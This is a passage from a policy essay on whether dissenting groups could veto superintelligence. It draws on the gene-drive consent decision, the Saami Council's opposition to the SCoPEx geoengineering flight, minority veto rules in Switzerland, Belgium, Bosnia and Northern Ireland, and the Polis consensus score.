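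Abundance wouldn't remove the holdout problem. A thousandfold gain makes each group's consent worth more, so a group could demand more for it. Drexler expects fear of conflict to restrain greed, but a group with a recognised veto could hold out without fighting anyone.

Some people also refuse for reasons that money can't address. The religious community that regards a superhuman mind as a sin would see an offer of a thousand times its present income as a bribe. A people whose treaties the state has broken may doubt that the money will arrive.

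Still, Drexler's plan is a good way to reduce the number of refusals. In the 2018 talk, he wanted policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept. Finding out what would persuade such different groups is worth doing under any voting rule.

### Gene drives and decision 14/19

Governments have already considered consent to engineered gene drives, a technology that might spread beyond where it is released. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more offspring than normal inheritance would allow, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Mosquitoes fly across borders, so a community that refused might get the altered insects anyway.

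The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in November 2018. The ETC Group, which campaigns against risky new technologies, had prepared a briefing for the delegates, *Synthetic Biology, Genome Editing and Gene Drives* (2018). The briefing argued that the meeting should extend the Convention's principles, including prior informed consent, to gene drives and other new kinds of genetic engineering. According to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, people in the negotiations said the aim was a moratorium on releases.

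The magazine reported that the UN had "put the brakes on gene drives". Intellectual Property Watch (2018) described the outcome more cautiously, as agreement on a precautionary approach. The text the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted, decision 14/19, is closer to Intellectual Property Watch's description.

In paragraph 10, the parties noted an expert group's conclusion that the FPIC of Indigenous peoples and local communities "might be warranted" before a release that may affect their knowledge, livelihoods, land or water. In paragraph 11, they called on governments to consider releases, including experimental ones, only after a scientific risk assessment and with measures in place to limit the harm. Governments should also have dealt with consent, but the parties qualified that condition heavily:

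- It applies only "where appropriate", and again only "where applicable".
- It can take the form of FPIC, of "prior and informed consent", or of "approval and involvement".
- It concerns only "potentially affected" peoples and communities.
- A government may have "sought or obtained" it.
- Everything must accord with "national circumstances and legislation".

"Sought or obtained" is the most damaging phrase, because a government could ask a people for its consent, hear a refusal, release the mosquitoes anyway, and still comply with the text. The reference to national legislation is nearly as bad for people across the border, who may have no standing under the law of the country that releases the insects. The parties also put Indigenous peoples and local communities in one category, which the UN's Indigenous bodies have since asked states to stop doing.

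Campaigners had hoped for a moratorium but got conditions that each government would largely interpret for itself. The parties extended the term of their expert group in the same decision, and in 2022 they set up a new one on synthetic biology. In a position paper on the new group's work, the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024), whose members support the research, presents gene drives as a possible answer to health and conservation problems that current methods can't solve.

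Even so, the decision is a useful precedent. Nearly every government accepted that a technology that spreads by itself raises a question of consent, but they did not give any group a veto. Anyone who proposes a consent rule for superintelligence should expect governments to ask for similar qualifications.

### The balloon flight at Kiruna

Solar geoengineering is closer to superintelligence, because its full-scale use would affect the whole planet. The best-known method is to spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth, much as a large volcanic eruption does. Harvard professors Frank Keutsch and David Keith designed a small experiment, SCoPEx, to study how such particles behave.

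They planned a test flight for June 2021 from the Esrange Space Center near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. According to the Keutsch Group, the balloon would carry no particles, and the flight would only test the equipment. The researchers chose Sweden because the Swedish Space Corporation had a slot that summer and the balloon could come down on land where very few people lived. That land was part of the Sami homeland, and nobody had consulted the Sami.

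The Saami Council, a federation of Sami organisations in four countries, heard about the flight from campaigners. On 24 February 2021, it wrote to the Swedish government, the Swedish Space Corporation and SCoPEx's independent advisory committee (Oksanen 2023, *Dimming the midnight sun?*). In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the council objected that the technology carried a risk of catastrophe and that nobody had consulted the Sami or Swedish society at large. It asked the committee and the corporation to cancel the flight, and demanded that no research of this kind go ahead until there was full global consensus that it was acceptable.

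The council's first request was granted within weeks. Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling* (2021), a blog post critical of the opponents, quotes the advisory committee's recommendation to suspend test flights in Sweden until the public there had been involved. The researchers supported the recommendation and said the process should include Indigenous people. By 1 April, the organisers had called off the June flight, according to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021).

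This refusal was confinable and fairly easy to honour. Harvard lost time and a launch slot, but it could have looked for another site. But the council also demanded "full global consensus", which, taken literally, is the unanimity rule. The table of vetoes shows the chances of getting approval under that rule.

The council then wrote to Harvard to ask for an end to the whole project, and more than 30 Indigenous organisations from around the world signed the letter. Åsa Larsson Blind, the council's vice president, told an online meeting that Indigenous peoples did not approve of solar geoengineering in their own territories "nor in any ecosystem anywhere". The council's petition page, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down*, likewise rejects the project "in Sweden or elsewhere". The Saami had never heard of solar geoengineering in January but were organising opposition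 to it on several continents by June, which shows how refusals can become correlated.

A balloon without particles would have had almost no effect on the Sami or their reindeer. The council mainly objected to where the research might lead, which would affect everyone. It had a strong claim to be consulted about a launch over Sami land, but FPIC gives it no authority to refuse on behalf of people elsewhere. The council is also separate from the elected Sami Parliament in Sweden, so its letter was not a formal refusal by that parliament.

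Other Indigenous groups have answered differently. The Manduburra, traditional owners of land and water by the Great Barrier Reef, consented to an Australian cloud-brightening experiment and sent an observer. In Canada, one of two Haida councils approved a project that put iron into the ocean to feed plankton, but many Haida rejected it. These consents were also limited. The Haida council, for example, could speak for its own members but not for the others who depend on the same ocean.

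SCoPEx never flew. The researchers suspended work in August 2023, and Keutsch announced in March 2024 that he would no longer pursue it. The Saami Council welcomed the news and hoped it would set a precedent. But Keutsch told a reporter, in remarks published in Scientific American, that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues", and he didn't mention the Sami. *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's official statement by Shaw and Stock, says the university will continue its research on solar geoengineering. The council's intervention clearly helped stop the 2021 flight, but the evidence that it ended the project is weaker, and the intervention did not end Harvard's research in the field.

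The argument from delay came up here too. Joshua Horton and David Keith argued in 2016 that stopping research would hurt poor countries most, because climate change will hit them hardest and they did the least to cause it. Global Resilience Institute's *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* quotes the climate scientist Ken Caldeira, who feared that a desperate government might one day rush to use the technology without knowing what it would do. He also called stopping harmless experiments a "very dangerous precedent." In *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change* (2023), the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse urges universities to engage with Indigenous voices but still thinks it wise to continue the research.

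Whyte had answered the argument from delay years earlier, in a 2012 chapter on consent whose abstract appears in Turtle Talk's *Kyle Whyte on Indigenous Peoples and Solar Radiation Management*. Supporters of early research often call it the lesser of two evils. Whyte says this makes any Indigenous objection look invalid before anyone has heard it, and that people have used similar arguments throughout history to silence Indigenous peoples. He also criticises proposals to consult them after scientists have planned or begun the research, because consent after the fact is meaningless. He wants Indigenous peoples to help design the consent process and researchers to treat them as sovereigns of their territories.

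AI companies use a similar argument when they say that a less careful rival will build superintelligence if they don't. The argument may be true, but a company could use it to dismiss any objection, so one that relies on it can't also claim to be asking for consent.

Whyte's 2018 essay is more pessimistic. He accepts that it's impossible to get direct consent from everyone geoengineering would affect, and notes that some scholars have turned to tacit or implicit consent instead. But he doubts that Indigenous peoples are in a position to give meaningful consent or dissent. Many have no recognised government, and others have far fewer staff and much less money than the agencies that consult them. They also never agreed to the colonial order that, in his view, helped cause the climate problem. By his reasoning, a veto over superintelligence would be of little use to a people without the money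 or staff to study what was being proposed.

After SCoPEx ended, the climate economist Gernot Wagner warned that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors" (Temple, 2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). The Saami Council had asked for a refusal that would apply everywhere, but the flight's organisers could cancel only their own flight.

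## Voting rules that count minorities separately

Switzerland, Belgium, Bosnia and Northern Ireland use voting rules that count some groups separately from the population as a whole. These rules fall between an ordinary majority vote, which would give the Sami no power to block solar geoengineering, and the full global consensus demanded by the Saami Council, which would let any dissenting group stop it everywhere.

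### Switzerland's double majority

Under article 142 of the Swiss constitution, a proposal put to "the People and Cantons" passes only if most voters and most cantons approve it. The popular result in each canton decides that canton's vote. Six of the 26 cantons have half a vote each, which makes 23 votes in all, so a proposal needs 12. The rule applies automatically to certain proposals, including every constitutional amendment.

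In November 2020, 50.7 per cent of voters approved an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage by businesses they control abroad. It failed because it won only 8.5 cantonal votes.

The Swiss adopted the double majority in 1848, a year after the Catholic cantons lost a short civil war, and it still favours small rural cantons. Uri, with about 37,000 residents, counts as much as Zurich, with about 1.6 million. The rule didn't help French speakers, another Swiss minority, in 2020, because most French-speaking cantons had voted yes. It protects groups that can win in enough cantons. A people of 5,000 in one valley couldn't use it, because even a whole canton can't block a proposal alone.

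### Belgium's alarm bell

Belgian members of parliament belong to a French or a Dutch language group. If three-quarters of one group sign a motion that a bill could gravely damage relations between the communities, parliament has to suspend it. The cabinet, which has equal numbers of French and Dutch speakers apart from the prime minister, then has 30 days to give a reasoned opinion. After that, parliament can pass the bill by an ordinary majority. A group can use this "alarm bell" procedure only once per bill, and never for the budget.

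French speakers rang the alarm bell in April 2010 over a bill to split Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde, an electoral district that let French speakers in the Flemish suburbs vote for Brussels candidates. The government had just fallen, and elections followed before parliament could vote. In September 2011 the parties agreed to split the district but let voters in six suburban municipalities keep voting for Brussels candidates, and parliament passed the law in 2012. The long negotiations probably did more to produce this compromise than the alarm bell, but the bell did prevent a vote that French speakers would have lost.

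Belgium gives each language group in parliament a veto over changes to the boundaries between language regions. Article 4 of the constitution, in Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*, allows such changes only with a majority in each group.

### Bosnia's vital interest veto

Bosnia's constitution, part of the 1995 peace agreement that ended the country's war, gives Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs five delegates each in the upper house, the House of Peoples. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of Bosnia and Herzegovina, a majority of any group's delegates can declare a proposal destructive to that group's vital interest. The proposal then needs the support of a majority of each group's delegates. If another group's delegates object to the declaration, a commission with one member from each group has five days to settle the dispute. If the commission fails, the case goes to the Constitutional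 Court.

The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina has declined to review some claims. In a 2008 case summarised by the court, Bosniak delegates challenged a parliamentary "conclusion", and the judges held that they could not review this kind of decision.

Court review takes time, though. In 2013 Bosnia had no valid law for issuing identity numbers to newborn children, and the delay led to large protests in Sarajevo. When a new law reached the upper house, Bosniak delegates blocked it because the government had rushed it through, the BiH Dayton Project reported. The court had to rule before parliament could go ahead, and the law did not pass until that November.

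Bosnia's two regions have similar vetoes. N1's *RS Constitutional Court rules no violation of Bosniak vital national interest* (2025) reports that in October 2025, judges in the mainly Serb region found that the region's new referendum law did not violate Bosniak rights.

Jewish and Roma citizens of Bosnia have no delegates in the House of Peoples and so no veto. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that barring them from standing for the house was discriminatory. Željko Komšić, as a member of the country's three-person presidency, later asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the regional rules that reserve the veto for the three main peoples, as reported in Avaz's *Komšić urges Constitutional Court that provisions on vital interest be declared unconstitutional*.

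### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. Unionists want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists want a united Ireland. After the 1998 peace agreement, any 30 members could sign a "petition of concern" against a measure, which then needed cross-community support. According to agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion*, this means either a majority of both unionists and nationalists, or 60 per cent of everyone voting, including 40 per cent of each community.

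The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* covers 2011 to 2016. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had enough seats to petition alone, and its members signed 86 of the 115 petitions. In November 2015 the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage by 53 to 52, but a DUP petition blocked it. Petitions also blocked any punishment for three of five members found guilty of misconduct.

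It is hard to see how same-sex marriage threatened unionists as a community. Alex Schwartz, a law lecturer quoted by The Detail, thought how the petition was used was a bigger problem than how often. He also found that the Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto. So the petition distorted the Assembly's work without stopping it.

The UK Parliament reformed the petition of concern in the *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022*. A petition still needs 30 members, but they can't all come from one party, and 30 members must confirm it after 14 days. A petition can't block punishment for misconduct or the vote on a bill's general principles.

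In January 2026 unionists used a petition to defeat a non-binding motion about observer status in the European Parliament. The parties had agreed not to petition against motions without legal effect, but the Assembly had never adopted standing orders to implement that agreement.

A more serious case followed in June, when members proposed raising the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14 for most offences. The DUP was two signatures short, and its leader appealed publicly for help, according to the Irish Examiner's *Delay to vote on age of criminal responsibility after Northern Ireland incidents*. Four members of another unionist party signed. Slugger O'Toole's *What you need to know* (2026) reports that 32 nationalists and 16 Alliance Party members later voted for the proposal, and 34 unionists voted against it. The proposal failed despite its 48 to 34 majority because Alliance members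 register as "other", so their votes didn't count as support from either community.

Slugger O'Toole's *One Bill, Three Stories, Zero Changes* (2026) points out that nationalists probably wanted the petition in 1998 as a defence against a unionist majority, but unionists now use it to block change. The peace agreement provides for a committee to check whether a disputed measure conforms with equality requirements, but the Assembly never follows this procedure. The Equality Coalition's *Assembly Executive Review Committee submission* (2025) proposes that the Human Rights Commission judge petitions.

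### Lijphart's case for the mutual veto

The Dutch-American political scientist Arend Lijphart made the best-known case for such vetoes in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). He thought the leaders of a deeply divided country should govern in a broad coalition, share posts and money proportionally, and let each group run its own affairs. He also supported a veto because, without one, a group inside the coalition could still lose a vote on something vital to it and might then stop cooperating.

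Lijphart knew that a veto could let a minority tyrannise everyone else, but he thought the danger was smaller than it looked. A group that overused its veto would invite others to use theirs. Having a veto would also make a group feel secure enough not to use it. Finally, every group would want to avoid deadlock.

Belgium's rare use of the alarm bell is consistent with the idea that the risk of retaliation discourages groups from using vetoes, though the alarm bell only delays a bill. Northern Ireland's experience before it reformed its petition of concern is evidence against the idea. Nationalists could retaliate, and their two main parties signed 29 petitions each, but this didn't restrain the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP). Losing seats restrained it more. After the DUP fell below 30 members in 2017, it needed allies to reach the 30 signatures required for a petition, and no petition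 succeeded until 2026, although the Assembly was not functioning for about half of that time.

His argument also relies on groups dealing with each other repeatedly. There might be only one vote that matters on superintelligence, and a group that expected never to need its neighbours' cooperation again would have little reason to hold back.

### Calhoun's concurrent majority

Lijphart acknowledged that his mutual veto was the same idea as John C. Calhoun's "concurrent majority". Calhoun was a US vice president and a senator from South Carolina who owned slaves and called slavery "a positive good". In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851, the year after his death, he argued that a majority of all voters should not be enough to govern. He wanted every interest that government might affect "unequally and injuriously" to decide separately, by its own majority, and to be able to block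 the rest.

He defended slavery and argued for a minority veto, which he expected to produce compromise, just as juries that must be unanimous usually agree. One of his examples was the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, an Indigenous confederacy whose council he described as acting only when every member nation agreed.

He most wanted to protect the slaveholding South, which a growing northern population was likely to outvote. In 1850 more than half the people of South Carolina were enslaved. A veto for the state would have belonged to its white minority, and enslaved people would have had no vote on how to use it.

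Calhoun's test is uncomfortably close to Anaya's, which depends on whether a decision affects Indigenous peoples in ways that others don't feel. But the valley's people refuse to let others flood their homes, while the slaveholders refused to stop enslaving other people. Article 46 of the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples reflects this difference by allowing restrictions that are strictly necessary to secure the rights of others.

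Applied to AI, Calhoun's test could help the wrong side, the companies that want to build superintelligence. A ban would hurt them more than almost anyone else, so they could claim to be a distinct interest and demand a veto.

### The Polis score

A constitution has to specify in advance which groups it will count. Polis, an online platform for large discussions, instead forms groups based on votes. Users submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike. The software could therefore identify people who reject superintelligence as a group even though they share no language or territory.

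The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis scores a statement. Polis estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees, then multiplies the groups' probabilities together. This is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", in which large groups get their way over the united opposition of a small one.

Suppose 1,000 people fall into a group of 900 and a group of 100, and vote on two statements:

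| | Agreement among the 900 | Agreement among the 100 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 |
| Statement B | 65% | 60% | 64.5% | 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 |

A majority vote would favour statement A, but Polis ranks statement B far higher. Polis can also add one to each group's agreements and two to its votes, so that a group with no votes yet starts at one-half. The scores then become about 0.097 for A and 0.389 for B.

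The score does not give either group a veto. A statement with 90 per cent agreement in one group and 40 per cent in the other scores 0.36, the same as one with 60 per cent in both, even though most of the second group rejects it. Using the lowest agreement rate instead would give the two statements scores of 0.40 and 0.60. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses this minimum and finds that in practice it closely tracks the Polis product.

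A bigger weakness is that the result depends on how the software draws the groups. Suppose it split the same 1,000 people along a different disagreement, into two groups of 500 with 50 of the objectors in each. Statement A would then have 82 per cent agreement in both groups, and its score would rise from 0.09 to 0.67 even though nobody had changed their vote.

The best-known use of the score in AI is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, contributing 1,127 statements and casting more than 38,000 votes. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, and the organisers used the score to pick statements that both groups supported. They left out a statement putting the common good above individual rights, and another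 putting individual liberty above collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about them. Anthropic trained a small model on the chosen principles and found that it was less biased than a model trained on the company's own principles and had similar abilities. The organisers did not ask participants whether Anthropic should build a more powerful chatbot.

No government appears to have used the Polis score to decide an AI policy in 2025 or 2026, although research on it has continued. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* reports that in four sets of Polis data, vaguer statements did not win more support across groups, and in some they won less. If the same is true of AI policy, the vagueness of "strong public buy-in" may not explain why Steve Bannon and Susan Rice agreed on it.

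### A vote on lifting the ban

Suppose again that the country of ten million votes by six million to four million to lift its ban on superintelligence.

Under the Swiss rule, the result depends on where supporters and opponents live. In a country of ten regions with a million voters each, a proposal passes if 60 per cent vote yes in every region. If 90 per cent vote yes in four regions and 40 per cent in the other six, the total is still six million, but the proposal fails because it loses most regions. The rule would give no extra protection to dissenters spread evenly across the country.

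A double majority, which requires approval from most people and most countries, might be more useful for a world vote. It would stop a few populous nations from deciding for everyone else. But it would also let 97 of the UN's 193 members block a proposal, and the 97 smallest have less than 5 per cent of the world's people.

The Belgian rule would give a recognised group a 30-day delay and an answer from the cabinet, after which the six million would win. A month's delay is minor compared with an irreversible mistake, but it would help only if the cabinet were willing to change its mind.

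Under the Bosnian rule, the valley's people could block the proposal if the constitution listed them. A court would then have to decide whether superintelligence threatened their vital interest in particular, even though it might threaten everyone's survival. If the judges reviewed only the procedure, as in the 2008 case, 5,000 voters could stop the whole country. The religious community of 40,000 would have no say unless the constitution listed it too.

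In Northern Ireland, opponents with 40 per cent of the Assembly's 90 seats could easily gather 30 signatures. But if unionists and nationalists each supported superintelligence by 60 to 40, the measure would still pass. The rule separately counts the communities that fought over Northern Ireland's future, and a disagreement about AI might divide both of them.

If a country tried to fix this by recognising opponents of superintelligence as a group with its own vote, it would in effect give a veto to anyone who said no. The group would refuse by definition, and anyone could join it the day before the vote.

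The Polis score has a similar problem if the software draws the groups from the yes-or-no question alone. One group would agree almost unanimously and the other hardly at all, so the score would be close to zero whatever the national result. Polis would be more useful before the referendum, when it might show, for example, that both sides could accept a long trial under outside control. The government could then put that trial to a vote.

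### Protections that need no veto

If none of these rules suits the dissenters, the government could still protect some of what they care about.

A society could let a minority opt out. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, object to insurance on religious grounds, and in 1965 the US Congress exempted self-employed members of such groups from Social Security taxes if they gave up the benefits. This works because an Amish farmer can live without a state pension whatever his neighbours do. A religious community could similarly refuse AI judges and teachers. Opting out would protect the community less if every employer and hospital outside it came to depend on AI, and would not protect it at all from a system that killed everyone.

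A people could instead control its own data and land. This protects more than an opt-out does, because a developer would need permission before using the people's songs or river, whereas under an opt-out it can usually proceed unless people object. Control also gives the people something to bargain with. But a company can usually find another river, and a developer can build a superintelligent model without training it on Sami songs.

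Compensation would suit people who expect to lose money, such as the truck driver who votes no to keep his job. Paying people for a risk of death is much harder. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one statistical death at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that rate, a one in 10,000 risk would cost $1,300 per person, or about $440 billion for all Americans. A 10 per cent risk would cost $1.3 million per person, or about $440 trillion, nearly four times the world's annual output. Even that is probably too low, because officials use the figure for small risks and most people would want far more to accept a large one. The company would also have to pay in advance, because no one would be alive to receive the money after an extinction.

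The government could also accept a duty to justify overriding a refusal, like the duty Canada has for land under Aboriginal title. Only this protection deals directly with the risk. Before lifting the ban, the government would have to show an independent court that superintelligence served a compelling need and that no less dangerous option would meet it. It could not rely on the six million votes. It might cite the dying patient, but the dissenters could reply that a much weaker AI might find her cure.

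The court could misjudge a technology that even its makers might not understand, and the ruling would bind only one government. Still, the duty has an advantage over a group veto, because the teacher in Oslo could demand the same justification as the Sami herder without first proving that she belonged to a people.
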